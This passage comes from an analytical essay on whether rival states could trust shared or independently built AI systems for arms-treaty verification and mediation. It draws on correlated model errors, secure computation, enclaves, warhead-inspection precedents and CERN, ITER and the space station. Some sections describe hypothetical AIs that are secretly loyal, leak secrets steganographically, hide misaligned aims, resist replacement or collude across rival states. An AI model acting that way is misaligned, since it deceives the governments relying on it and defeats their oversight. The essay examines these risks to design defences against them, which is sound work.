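Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

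All three of those models are American, and evidence on pairs of American and Chinese models is more limited. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from four American and two Chinese developers on questions about financial documents. The models' failures had an average correlation of 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under a provisional regrading. With only 41 questions, the study shows little more than that these failures were not independent.

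Similar wording is less informative. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave many models open-ended requests and scored how similar their responses were. Responses from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, and the two models used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. The researchers suggested shared data, or training on text generated by other models, as possible causes. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8, just because they answered the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues adjusted for this.

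People who work separately also make the same mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had read ambiguous instructions the same way. Nogueira and colleagues ran a similar test on programs written by twelve language models. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Two separately built AIs could likewise misread an ambiguous treaty clause in the same way.

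States can measure the risk of shared failure without seeing each other's weights. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to judge how differently 38 models wrote, since texts with similar patterns compress well together. The models that wrote most differently had about half as much shared failure above chance as those that wrote most alike. This creates a dilemma for Shulman's proposal, because a common published method lets each state reproduce the other's work, but the more closely both follow it, the less the agreement between their AIs proves.

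### What agreement is worth

Suppose each state's AI must say whether a missile test broke a treaty. Before they answer, a violation is as likely as not, and each AI is wrong with probability e, whichever answer is true. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

e² + ρe(1 − e)

and the chance that both are right is (1 − e)² + ρe(1 − e). With e at 0.08, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the results are:

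| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| Both wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| They disagree | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| An agreed answer is right | 99.2% | 94.9% |

One AI would be right 92% of the time. If a second AI agreed with it, the chance of error would fall from 8% to less than 1% if their errors were independent, but only to about 5% with the measured correlation between their errors. The two AIs would also disagree less often than independent ones, which could make them look more reliable than they are.

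Adding more models helps little. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in different models' numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 models provided as much information as 1.65 independent estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Agreement isn't reliable even when the models are confident, because *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

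These figures all concern unintended mistakes. A planted loyalty should be easier to catch by comparing the two AIs, because Beijing would not deliberately build an AI that favours Washington. If each government biased its system in its own favour, the two AIs' answers would diverge and reveal the bias. Agreement between them is therefore stronger evidence against a hidden loyalty, which is the hardest fault to detect in an audit, than against a shared mistake.

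The protection fails if one state can influence the other's training. A Chinese model trained on an American model's output could pick up that model's slant. A state could also plant text in public sources that its rival later uses for training, much as a lone researcher's text ended up in DeepSeek's training data.

### When one AI is much better

Comparing the two AIs' answers works less well in the early period that worried Shulman, when one state has a large lead. Suppose the leader's AI is right 95% of the time and its rival's 70%. AIs of different ability may make nearly independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. If the errors were fully independent, an answer both AIs gave would be right 98% of the time.

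The two AIs would disagree on 32% of questions, and the leading state's AI would be right in 89% of those cases. The weaker state would usually do best to believe its rival's AI over its own, even though it built its own to avoid having to do that. It could treat each disagreement as a warning and cross-examine the stronger system, but it would have to do this for about a third of all questions.

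The gap can also vary by subject. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026), a test on Chinese culture, found that American models trailed Chinese ones by about 6.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 16 on short answers. An American AI might count missiles as well as a Chinese one but still misread a Chinese leader's speech.

A proposal called Plan A would narrow the general gap. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team want the United States and China to publish how they train their models and to let companies in several countries reach comparable capability. That would provide the published method and rough equality that a fair comparison needs. The team puts the chance of such a deal at 5% to 20%, and the leading state would have to give up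 much of its advantage.

### Questions without a fossil record

Either state can check how many launchers stand at a base, but many of the questions governments care about most call for forecasts, which nobody can check until it is too late to help. Shulman pointed out that a model can practise on millions of separate predictions about individual lives, whereas there is only one history of recessions and wars. Two AIs that forecast crises would therefore have learned from the same few examples.

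*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because forecasters who all sensibly give an event a 70% chance will all miss in the same direction if it doesn't happen. But the models also overestimated, on average, how likely events were. If two rival states' AI advisers shared that tendency, each could give its government too high an estimate of the chance that the other side would attack, and their agreement would make the false alarm more convincing.

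Models can also share a biased view of history. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models made very similar errors about the history of writing systems. On questions of value, such as whether Taiwan ought to be part of China, agreement between the two AIs would show only that they had similar training.

Shulman's argument also depends on both governments wanting accurate answers. Chinese rules on political content would make a Chinese model depart from the published method on the topics in dispute. He proposes reading what the model treats as true instead of what its developers trained it to say, but current interpretability tools are not reliable enough for that.

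### AIs that can read each other's code

Besides comparing answers, two separate AIs might be able to cooperate without trust through program equilibrium, an idea the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Suppose two states each choose once whether to limit their weapons or race. If both limit, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing earns a state more points whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3.

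Now suppose each state hands its decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code. One state submits a program that limits if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. If the rival submits the same program, both states get 3. If the rival submits any other program, the first state's program races and the rival gets at most 1. Neither state can gain by switching from the shared program, so cooperation holds even though they play only once.

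Two separately built AIs would fail this test because they are not copies. Later theorists designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will too, but nobody can prove how a large language model will behave in every negotiation. Each state would also have to disclose its model's weights and show that this model makes the decision. It would have to give up the power to overrule the model too, because reading the AI's code doesn't reveal what the state will do if a general can countermand the AI.

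A short conventional program is a more realistic candidate. Two states could write one that releases each side's monthly inspection data only if the other side's data has arrived in the agreed form. Each state could read every line of the program and wouldn't need to understand the other's AI.

### Agreement against both states

Comparing answers protects the states much less if both AIs have an aim that neither government intended. If a flaw in the published training method makes models resist replacement, both AIs could do so, and each would appear to confirm the other's advice. Kokotajlo considers it plausible that a capable AI with the wrong aims would hide them until it no longer needed to. Letting two such AIs read each other's code could make matters worse, because it would help them cooperate with each other as well as with their governments.

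*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, both caused by superintelligent AI. A treaty could lead rival governments to a similar outcome. For example, the American and Chinese AI advisers might both recommend a jointly designed AI to enforce an arms agreement, and each government might ask its own adviser to check the design. If the advisers shared an aim of their own, both could approve a treaty AI that served neither country.

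Shared errors suggest that one AI may be a poor check on another. They are not evidence of collusion, since two models can make the same mistake without a common purpose. Plan A has independently trained AIs monitor each other while human-led teams try to defeat the monitoring. The monitoring also works only to the extent that the AIs differ.

States could make collusion harder by keeping the two systems from communicating directly and sealing each one's answer before revealing the other's. They could mix in questions whose answers human experts already know, which would also reveal shared errors. They could also use an older, weaker model as an extra reader. It would miss more, but it would be less likely to share the newer models' mistakes or aims.

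### Which roles need a single system

Rival states don't need a shared AI for translation or private advice. Each delegation can compare its own system's translation with the other's. A government that consults its own AI for advice can keep its questions from the other side, and the two sides need to compare answers only on facts that both must accept.

To verify a treaty, rival states need shared evidence and definitions more than a shared AI. Each state's AI can count bombers in the same satellite images, and human analysts can check any airfield where the counts differ. But some evidence, such as the design of a warhead, is too secret to show the rival. Both states then have to trust one device that examines the evidence and reports only the result they agreed to share.

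It is harder to replace a mediator with two separate AIs, because one person or system has to receive both sides' secrets. In the earlier example of a ceiling on missile launchers, neither state's own AI would know both sides' limits. The two AIs could bargain, but each would represent one side and have a reason to hide that side's limit, so they might miss a deal that both governments would have accepted.

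A binding arbiter has to give one ruling, and two AIs may give different ones. The states could agree to obey only rulings that both AIs support, but the AIs would probably disagree on the cases the states most need to settle. A third AI could cast the deciding vote, but both states would then have to trust the same AI.

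## Keeping each side's secrets from the other

A mediator is useful because each government tells the mediator things it hides from the other. In the missile launcher example, one state would go as low as 600 and the other as high as 900, but neither would admit its limit, because a rival that learned it could hold out for that figure. A shared AI that collects both limits is therefore a valuable target for espionage.

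Secrets can escape in three ways. The maker could build a leak into the model or the software around it. Whoever runs the computers could read the messages as the model processes them. Even if both are honest, the mediator's answers can reveal one side's secrets to the other, because a useful proposal depends on what both sides said.

### Computing on secrets without pooling them

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their secret numbers without showing them to anyone. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the problem in 1982 with the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth.

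The two states negotiating over launchers have a similar problem, and they could use locked boxes to find out whether any ceiling would suit both. The second state, which would accept a ceiling of up to 900, takes six identical boxes with removable labels from 500 to 1,000 in steps of 100. It puts a "yes" slip in each box labelled 900 or lower and a "no" slip in the others, then locks them all. The first state, alone in the room, picks the box that matches its own minimum of 600, removes the label and destroys the other boxes. The two states open the remaining box together and read "yes". The first state has learned only that its rival's maximum is at least 600, and the second only that its rival's minimum is at most 900.

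Real protocols use encryption instead of boxes. They can compute any formula the parties can write as a fixed series of additions and multiplications, including Nash's bargaining solution. Each multiplication of secret numbers takes extra encrypted computation or messages, which hardly matters for a formula with a few hundred steps. But a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces.

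Multiparty computation also requires the parties to express their positions as numbers. Suppose a delegation would accept a pause in training large models if the pause exempted safety research. Someone has to judge what counts as safety research, because no fixed formula can. The method therefore works better for negotiating a single number or comparing two counts than for the open-ended reasoning that makes a language model attractive as a mediator.

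### A mediator inside a chip

A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that runs code its operator cannot read or alter. The chip can also send outsiders a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code it is running. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes both features in existing hardware. An Nvidia AI chip can already show that it is genuine, that it has the latest security updates, and that a particular program is running inside its enclave.

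Two states could run a language model as a mediator inside such an enclave. They would first agree on the model, its instructions and the software around it, and check the attestation against what they had approved. Each would then encrypt its position so that only the enclave could read it. The model would look for terms both could accept and return either a proposal or a statement that it had found none, and the enclave would delete everything else. The host would see only encrypted traffic.

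The states would no longer have to trust the host, but they would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The chip signs its attestation with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. By certifying a fake chip, a manufacturer could make a machine that records every message look like a genuine enclave. Nvidia is an American company, so Beijing would have to assume that Washington could pressure it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft by the researcher Naci Cankaya, argues that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own governments. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the enclaves on existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

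An enclave does not stop a disloyal model from leaking secrets. A model secretly loyal to one state could reveal the other's limit through the wording of an innocent-looking proposal, for example by choosing between "shall" and "will" in each clause. Seven such choices can encode any whole number from 0 to 127. The states could prevent most of this leakage by restricting the mediator to very short answers.

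### What "deal" and "no deal" give away

Even the shortest useful answers leak. Suppose the second state would concede anything up to a secret limit between 0 and 100. The first state enters a demand, and the mediator replies "deal" if the demand is within the limit and "no deal" if it is not. The first state enters 50 and gets "deal", so the limit is at least 50. It enters 75 and gets "no deal", so the limit is below 75. Each answer halves the remaining range, and after seven the range is

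100 / 2⁷ ≈ 0.8

If the limit is 62, the seven demands are 50, 75, 62.5, 56.25, 59.4, 60.9 and 61.7, and the first state learns that the limit is between 61.7 and 62.5. Multiparty computation and enclaves would not prevent this, because both would give the same answers.

A single proposal can reveal even more. If the first state knows that the mediator always proposes the midpoint between the two states' limits, it can double a proposed ceiling of 750 launchers and subtract its own limit of 600 to learn that its rival's limit is 900. A mediator that picked at random among the ceilings acceptable to both would reveal less, since the first state would learn only that its rival's limit was no lower than the proposed figure.

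The two governments could cap the number of queries. Three queries would still leave a range of 12.5 points in which the other side's limit could lie. The governments could also make an answer of "deal" binding, so that a state probing with a low demand would have to settle for it. A state could still start with a high demand and lower it after each refusal without committing to anything, so refusals would have to count toward the cap. The cap would also have to cover related talks, because a state that had used up its queries about launchers could otherwise learn much the same from queries about warheads.

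Another defence is to add noise to the answers. If the mediator gave the wrong answer a quarter of the time, each answer would carry only about 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, and finding the limit would take roughly 35 queries instead of seven. But that error rate is hard to accept when one answer might decide a negotiation.

It would be better for the mediator to lower the second state's limit once, at the start, by a secret random amount of up to 10 points, and use the lowered figure throughout. Persistent questioning would then uncover only the lowered figure, and the true limit could be up to 10 points higher. The mediator would never announce a deal that the second state would reject, but it would miss some deals where the two positions overlapped by less than 10 points.

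### The record of warhead inspection

Arms-control researchers have spent decades on a simpler version of this problem. If a treaty required states to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors would need to know that a sealed container held a real one. Measuring the warhead's radiation could show this, but it would also reveal how much nuclear material the warhead contains and how that material is arranged. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this with information barriers, devices that examine secret material and let out only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

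In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain that the host of a warhead inspection fears the measuring device will leak its measurements, whether by design or through a malfunction. The inspector fears a hidden switch that lets the host pass off a fake warhead as real. Taking the device apart after an inspection would reassure the inspector, but could expose the data the device is supposed to protect.

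Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. According to their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), each country built a prototype from the joint design. The device showed a green light if it detected enough of the declared material and a red light if it did not, then deleted its data. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any component for a spare, and could take the original away to examine.

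The two countries tested the prototypes in June 2009, in a mock inspection where Norway played a nuclear power called Torland and Britain played the inspecting state, Luvania. Both devices worked, but the test left out much of the problem of trust. The mock warhead contained cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in that revealed nothing about real weapons, and the inspectors did not check the host's equipment for tampering during the exercise.

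The team later measured real plutonium, checking whether the ratio of two isotopes passed an agreed threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom still called the device a research tool in their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*. Delegates from 13 other countries had agreed at a 2011 workshop that systems both sides could trust needed major technological development. The 2015 paper also says that an inspection system must make each state confident of catching any cheating, "regardless of the level of trust between the parties".

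Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no information barrier had ever satisfied both host and inspector, and attributed this to mistrust of the electronics. They were describing a record of research, not a failed negotiation. Many of the devices were complicated; one that American researchers built to support a joint project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency used five computers.

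Kütt and Glaser's prototype ran on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, and compared an object's radiation with a stored reference in two to three minutes. The computer's processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its entire circuit. Its designers in the 1970s could not plausibly have planted a backdoor for warhead inspections that nobody had yet planned. Philippe and Glaser (2014) went further and proposed detectors with no electronics.

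A language model cannot use either solution, because it needs the powerful modern chips that are hardest to inspect. A shared AI mediator would also have to handle secrets far more varied than a radiation reading and give answers far more varied than a red or green light.

### Guarantee hardware and a shared data centre

One way to make AI chips trustworthy is to have a simpler chip control the data that enters and leaves them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called flexHEG, whose design would be public. The simpler chip, called a guarantee processor, reads the data passing in both directions and signs statements about it. It could certify that a state had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without disclosing the exact amount. A sealed enclosure holds both chips and erases their secret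 keys if anyone tampers with it.

The most useful feature for a shared AI is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, in which a leading state could send its model in encrypted form to flexHEG chips on its rival's territory. The rival could then question the model in private without fear that the leader would cut it off, but could not copy or alter the weights. This arrangement would weaken the leader's case for keeping its best model at home. It would also stop the rival from studying the weights freely, so the two states would need a separate agreement on audits.

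Both states would have to trust the guarantee processor itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals design it together from scratch and justify every choice, because subtle weaknesses are hard to spot in a finished design. They mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Alternatively, each device could contain two processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differed. The blocs could also each build an enclosure for the device, with one enclosure inside the other.

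Aarne and Petrie also propose extensive testing of about one in every 1,000 finished devices. Like spot checks on a model's answers, this would probably expose large-scale sabotage but almost certainly miss a single compromised device, which may be enough to steal a model.

The two states could instead do the sensitive work in one place. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware and code both sides have verified. Simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres would send it evidence, and it would use private computations to check whether each state was complying. Harack and colleagues think this is possible within a few years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious in 2024, calling mutually trusted computing "a tall order". A mediator would need much less hardware than a system for monitoring every large data centre, so a guarded room might be enough,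 though the states would still have to agree on who held it.

### Replacing the trusted chip with a beam of light

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme meant to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. The owner of a data centre has to show a rival that it is running only the work it has declared.

1. Devices that the rival trusts sit on every cable in and out of the data centre and compute hashes of the passing data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal what the data says.
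2. The devices send the rival only these hashes, over an optical fibre. A splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the owner an identical copy. The owner can therefore confirm that nothing except correct hashes has left the building.
3. The rival later picks some of the hashes. The owner has to put the matching data into a sealed facility, which reruns the work and reports only whether it followed the rules.

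A rigged hashing device could still leak secrets through tiny variations in timing. To prevent this, the owner's equipment resends the hashes on its own schedule, and another splitter lets the rival's device confirm that the owner has not changed them.

Cankaya's draft applies the same idea inside the sealed facility. Each side brings its own computers, both sets process the same data, and each side checks the other's results. The rival's computers have access to the owner's secrets, but the owner monitors the fibre that carries everything those computers send out.

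Two states could house a mediator in a similar way. Each would install its own machine running the same model. Both machines would receive both governments' positions, and a proposal would leave the room only if the two machines produced exactly the same text. Neither state would need to trust the other's chips, but both would have to trust that nothing else could leave the room, because a hidden radio or a signal sent through the power supply would defeat the scheme. Engineers would also have to make two different machines produce identical text, since small rounding differences can change a model's answer.

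These rounding differences also create a way to leak secrets. An inspector who reruns a model's work has to tolerate slight mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a dishonest operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or piece of a word). At that rate, a 70-token answer, or about 50 words, could carry a secret limit between 0 and 100. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 AI chips could secretly send out a large model in under three days. Making reruns match exactly would prevent most of this leakage.

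A device can also send one bit to whoever is watching by failing on purpose, so Cankaya's draft calls for an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the states would start to suspect cheating. The scheme still needs a hardware demonstration. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that optical taps within a data centre would add about 0.2% to 1.5% to its upfront cost.

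### How many random checks are enough

The rival does not have to check everything. Suppose a fraction p of the traffic breaks the rules. A random check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n checks all come back clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a fraction p of the traffic breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks find no violations is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If n checks find no violations, the rival can be 95% confident that less than 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules. Three hundred clean checks put the limit at 1%, and 10,000 put it at 0.03%, regardless of the data centre's size.

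The rule assumes that checks detect every violation they cover. If they missed half, the limit would double to 6/n. A small share of requests can also be a large number of them. In Cankaya's draft, a hypothetical fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.03% of that is about 5 million. That limit might be acceptable under a treaty that a state could profitably break only on a large scale. It is far too loose for a mediator, because a state could lose the negotiation over one leaked answer. But a mediator gives few answers, so both states could check every one before it left the room.

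A zero-knowledge proof might eventually replace the sealed facility. It convinces a checker that someone has performed a computation correctly without revealing the secret data behind it. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), producing such proofs for language models is still thousands of times slower than running the model. Proving only a random sample of answers reduces the burden. By the draft's figures, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights, enough to rule out a violation rate above roughly 0.03%. However, the host that produces the proof still sees the data, so the proof would show two rival governments that the mediator had run as agreed, but not that the host had kept their secrets.

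### The cryptography underneath

Most of these schemes rely on encryption, digital signatures or hashes, and the discoveries of 2026 affected some of the assumptions behind them more than others. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis matters least in practice. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. An attempt to break a standard hash function with this algorithm would involve fewer than a million variables.

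The faster quantum attack on some structured lattices is more relevant because new encryption standards use lattices of that general kind, though it poses no practical threat to them yet. Kanno (2026), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), discusses a paper of 24 November on a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms. Chips commonly use the ECDSA signature method for attestation, and its security depends on the elliptic-curve version of the discrete logarithm problem. A subexponential algorithm can still be much too slow to break the keys in use, as the 3-SAT result shows.

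A rival can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when better methods arrive. A government's true limit in a missile negotiation might still be sensitive ten years later. Three or more parties can avoid this risk with multiparty protocols that split each secret into random pieces, as long as most of the parties do not collude. The security of these protocols does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. Two states cannot compare their limits this way on their own, so they would have to rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions or bring in a third party that each trusted not to side with the other.

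## Joint construction: CERN, ITER and the International Space Station as precedents

An audit begins after the maker has made most of the important choices. If two rival states built an AI together, each could watch those choices being made. Britain and Norway worked this way on their warhead detector. Advocates of a joint AI project often cite much larger collaborations between governments, including the particle physics laboratory CERN, the fusion reactor ITER and the International Space Station.

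### What building together adds to inspection

Anyone who hides a loyalty in a model has to tamper with its training, for example by planting documents, choosing the random numbers or rewarding the wrong answers. The finished weights may show no trace of this, but a colleague might notice it happening. Engineers from both states could approve each batch of training text, generate the random numbers together and read the examples used in post-training. They would still miss a lot, because no team can read all of the training text.

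People who were present during construction can also tell a mistake from sabotage more easily, because they know what went into the training data. Each state would have a stake in the result, because its own diplomats would depend on the model. That would discourage careless work, but it would not discourage a state from training the model to favor it only when answering its rival's questions.

Joint construction also carries a risk that audits don't. If an American company builds the model alone, Washington has little reason to fear that it favours China, but it has more reason if Chinese engineers share the work. Suppose each government sees a 20% chance that the other will try to make the model secretly loyal to it, and each needs to be 90% confident that the model is sound. If neither side catches an attempt, each government becomes more confident, as it would after a clean audit. With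 a 70% chance of catching an attempt, both governments reach 93% confidence and can rely on the model. With a 30% chance, both reach only 85%, and neither would use it. China would also have declined an American model, but the United States would have trusted one it had built alone. Building together therefore helps only if each team is good at detecting tampering by the other.

### One base model and two versions

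In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose a joint laboratory mainly as a way to end the AI race. They argue that because a model costs almost nothing to copy, a leading state could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its best model. But a promise to share isn't credible, because the leader could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. If the two countries jointly ran the best laboratory in the world, each would know that it had access to the most advanced AI.

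The plan would merge a top laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into the merged laboratory. It would train one base model and fine-tune two versions of it, one for each country's politics and values. The countries would also split the computing power for running finished models roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib point out that the best model is of little use to a state that can run only one ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

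Joint construction would close the capability gap that makes a shared AI hard to trust in the early period. Neither country would depend on a model its rival had built alone, and anyone planting a loyalty during pretraining would have to hide it from the other country's staff. If the partnership collapsed, each country could keep the last common model, provided it held the weights and its share of the computers were on its own territory.

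However, the plan moves much of the problem into fine-tuning. Bladon and Bent found Qwen's strong preference for China only after post-training, and two versions of one base model could differ just as much from each other. That is acceptable for private advice, because each government wants an adviser on its own side. A mediator or treaty verifier would have to be a third version that the two countries fine-tuned together, which would raise all the earlier questions about what neutral means. The American and Chinese versions would also be poor checks on each other, since both would inherit the base model's errors and any backdoor in it.

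A state could also run a secret project, holding back its best researchers or using what it learned in the joint laboratory to build a better model at home. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two countries' researchers, because they want both countries to advance together. But each government would still have to check that the other had no better model elsewhere, so the laboratory would need outside verification of the kind that Harack and colleagues propose for data centres.

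### CERN and open science

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, dates from 1954. Louis de Broglie, a French physicist worried about the decline of European physics, had proposed such a laboratory in 1949, though Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, credits the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi with most of the work. Cost was another motive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. The cost of training the largest AI models has risen in a similar way.

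CERN has historically focused on fundamental science, according to Chatham House. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. This openness made cooperation across political divides fairly easy. Soviet institutes worked with CERN from the 1960s, and American and Chinese physicists now take part in the same experiments, although neither country was among its 25 member states as of mid-2025.

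After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN suspended Russia's observer status. It let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024, which ended the participation of about 500 researchers at Russian institutes. It kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international body based in Russia. The experiments continued, and the researchers who left took no secrets with them because CERN publishes its results, whereas engineers leaving a joint AI laboratory would know how to build its models.

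Physicists at CERN use more than one detector for their most important results. Two large teams built detectors of different designs, ATLAS and CMS, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012. In this respect CERN is a better precedent for two separately built AIs than for a shared one.

### ITER and the cost of sharing the work

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, grew out of the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed international cooperation on fusion. Goldstein and Salib recall that Reagan also asked Gorbachev at the summit whether their countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded, and that Gorbachev agreed they could. Goldstein and Salib think powerful AI could be a similar common threat.

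The treaty to build the reactor took another 21 years. The United States left the project in the late 1990s, after Congress objected to the cost, and returned in 2003. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the treaty in 2006. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction cost and each of the others about 9%.

ITER's members contribute mostly finished parts instead of money. Each wants its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so several members often make the same kind of part. Europe and Japan both made the large D-shaped magnets. This spreads knowledge but makes the parts harder to fit together. Some sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel arrived with edges that didn't match closely enough to weld, and engineers had to repair them.

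The 2006 estimate for building ITER was about €5 billion. Later official estimates passed €20 billion, and nobody knows the exact total because members contribute so much in kind. The first plans had the reactor starting up in about 2016. A schedule announced in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034 and added about €5 billion to the cost.

Russia remained a member of ITER after 2022 and kept delivering parts, including a ring-shaped magnet that reached the site in February 2023. The project shows that the United States, China and Russia can build something together while their relations are poor. But the reactor will not supply electricity, and its design has little military use, so no member gives up much by sharing what it learns.

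A delay like this would ruin the laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose, because their argument depends on it staying ahead of everyone else. If it fell even a year behind, each government would again have to wonder what its rival was building in secret.

### The space station and mutual dependence

The International Space Station is the closest of the three to a project between military rivals. The United States had planned a station with Europe, Japan and Canada, and invited Russia to join in 1993. Washington wanted Russia's experience of long space flights and wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran. The first module, which Russia built with American money, went into orbit in 1998.

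Russia and the United States each supplied things the other needed on the International Space Station. Russian engines and cargo ships raise the station's orbit, while American solar panels and gyroscopes provide much of its power and keep it correctly oriented. Between the last space shuttle flight in 2011 and SpaceX's first crewed flight in 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian Soyuz spacecraft.

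The space station's partners share the information they need to connect their modules and run them safely, but each can keep its design and manufacturing details private. A language model can't be divided this way because training adjusts its weights together. Two teams could contribute separate training data, but neither could isolate part of the finished model and vouch for how that part behaves.

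In February 2022, the head of Russia's space agency publicly asked who would save the International Space Station from an uncontrolled fall if the West stopped cooperating. That July, his successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. But in the same month, Russia and the United States agreed to carry each other's crew members, and in 2023 Russia committed to stay until 2028, while the other partners had committed to 2030.

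Dependence probably kept the partnership going, but both sides have worked to reduce it. NASA has tested using American cargo ships to raise the station's orbit, and in 2024 it hired SpaceX to build the craft that will bring the station down. Likewise, a state would probably use a jointly built AI while training its own to replace it.

The United States shared the International Space Station with its rival Russia, but US law kept China out. Since 2011, a clause in US spending laws, known as the Wolf Amendment, has barred NASA from working directly with China or Chinese companies without special approval. China built its own station, Tiangong, and completed it in 2022.

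The three projects treated Russia differently after 2022. CERN could run without Russia and ended its cooperation, while ITER and the space station still needed Russian parts and continued theirs. Membership may also explain the difference, since CERN's members are mostly European supporters of Ukraine and ITER's include China and India. Three cases are too few to show which mattered more.

### Rivals and allies in the proposals for a "CERN for AI"

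Most proposals for a "CERN for AI" are about catching up with the United States and China or staying ahead of China. In the International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, the first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later, in tiers that would protect sensitive technology. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a plan for "bridge powers", which exclude the United States and China, to pool their computers, researchers and data.

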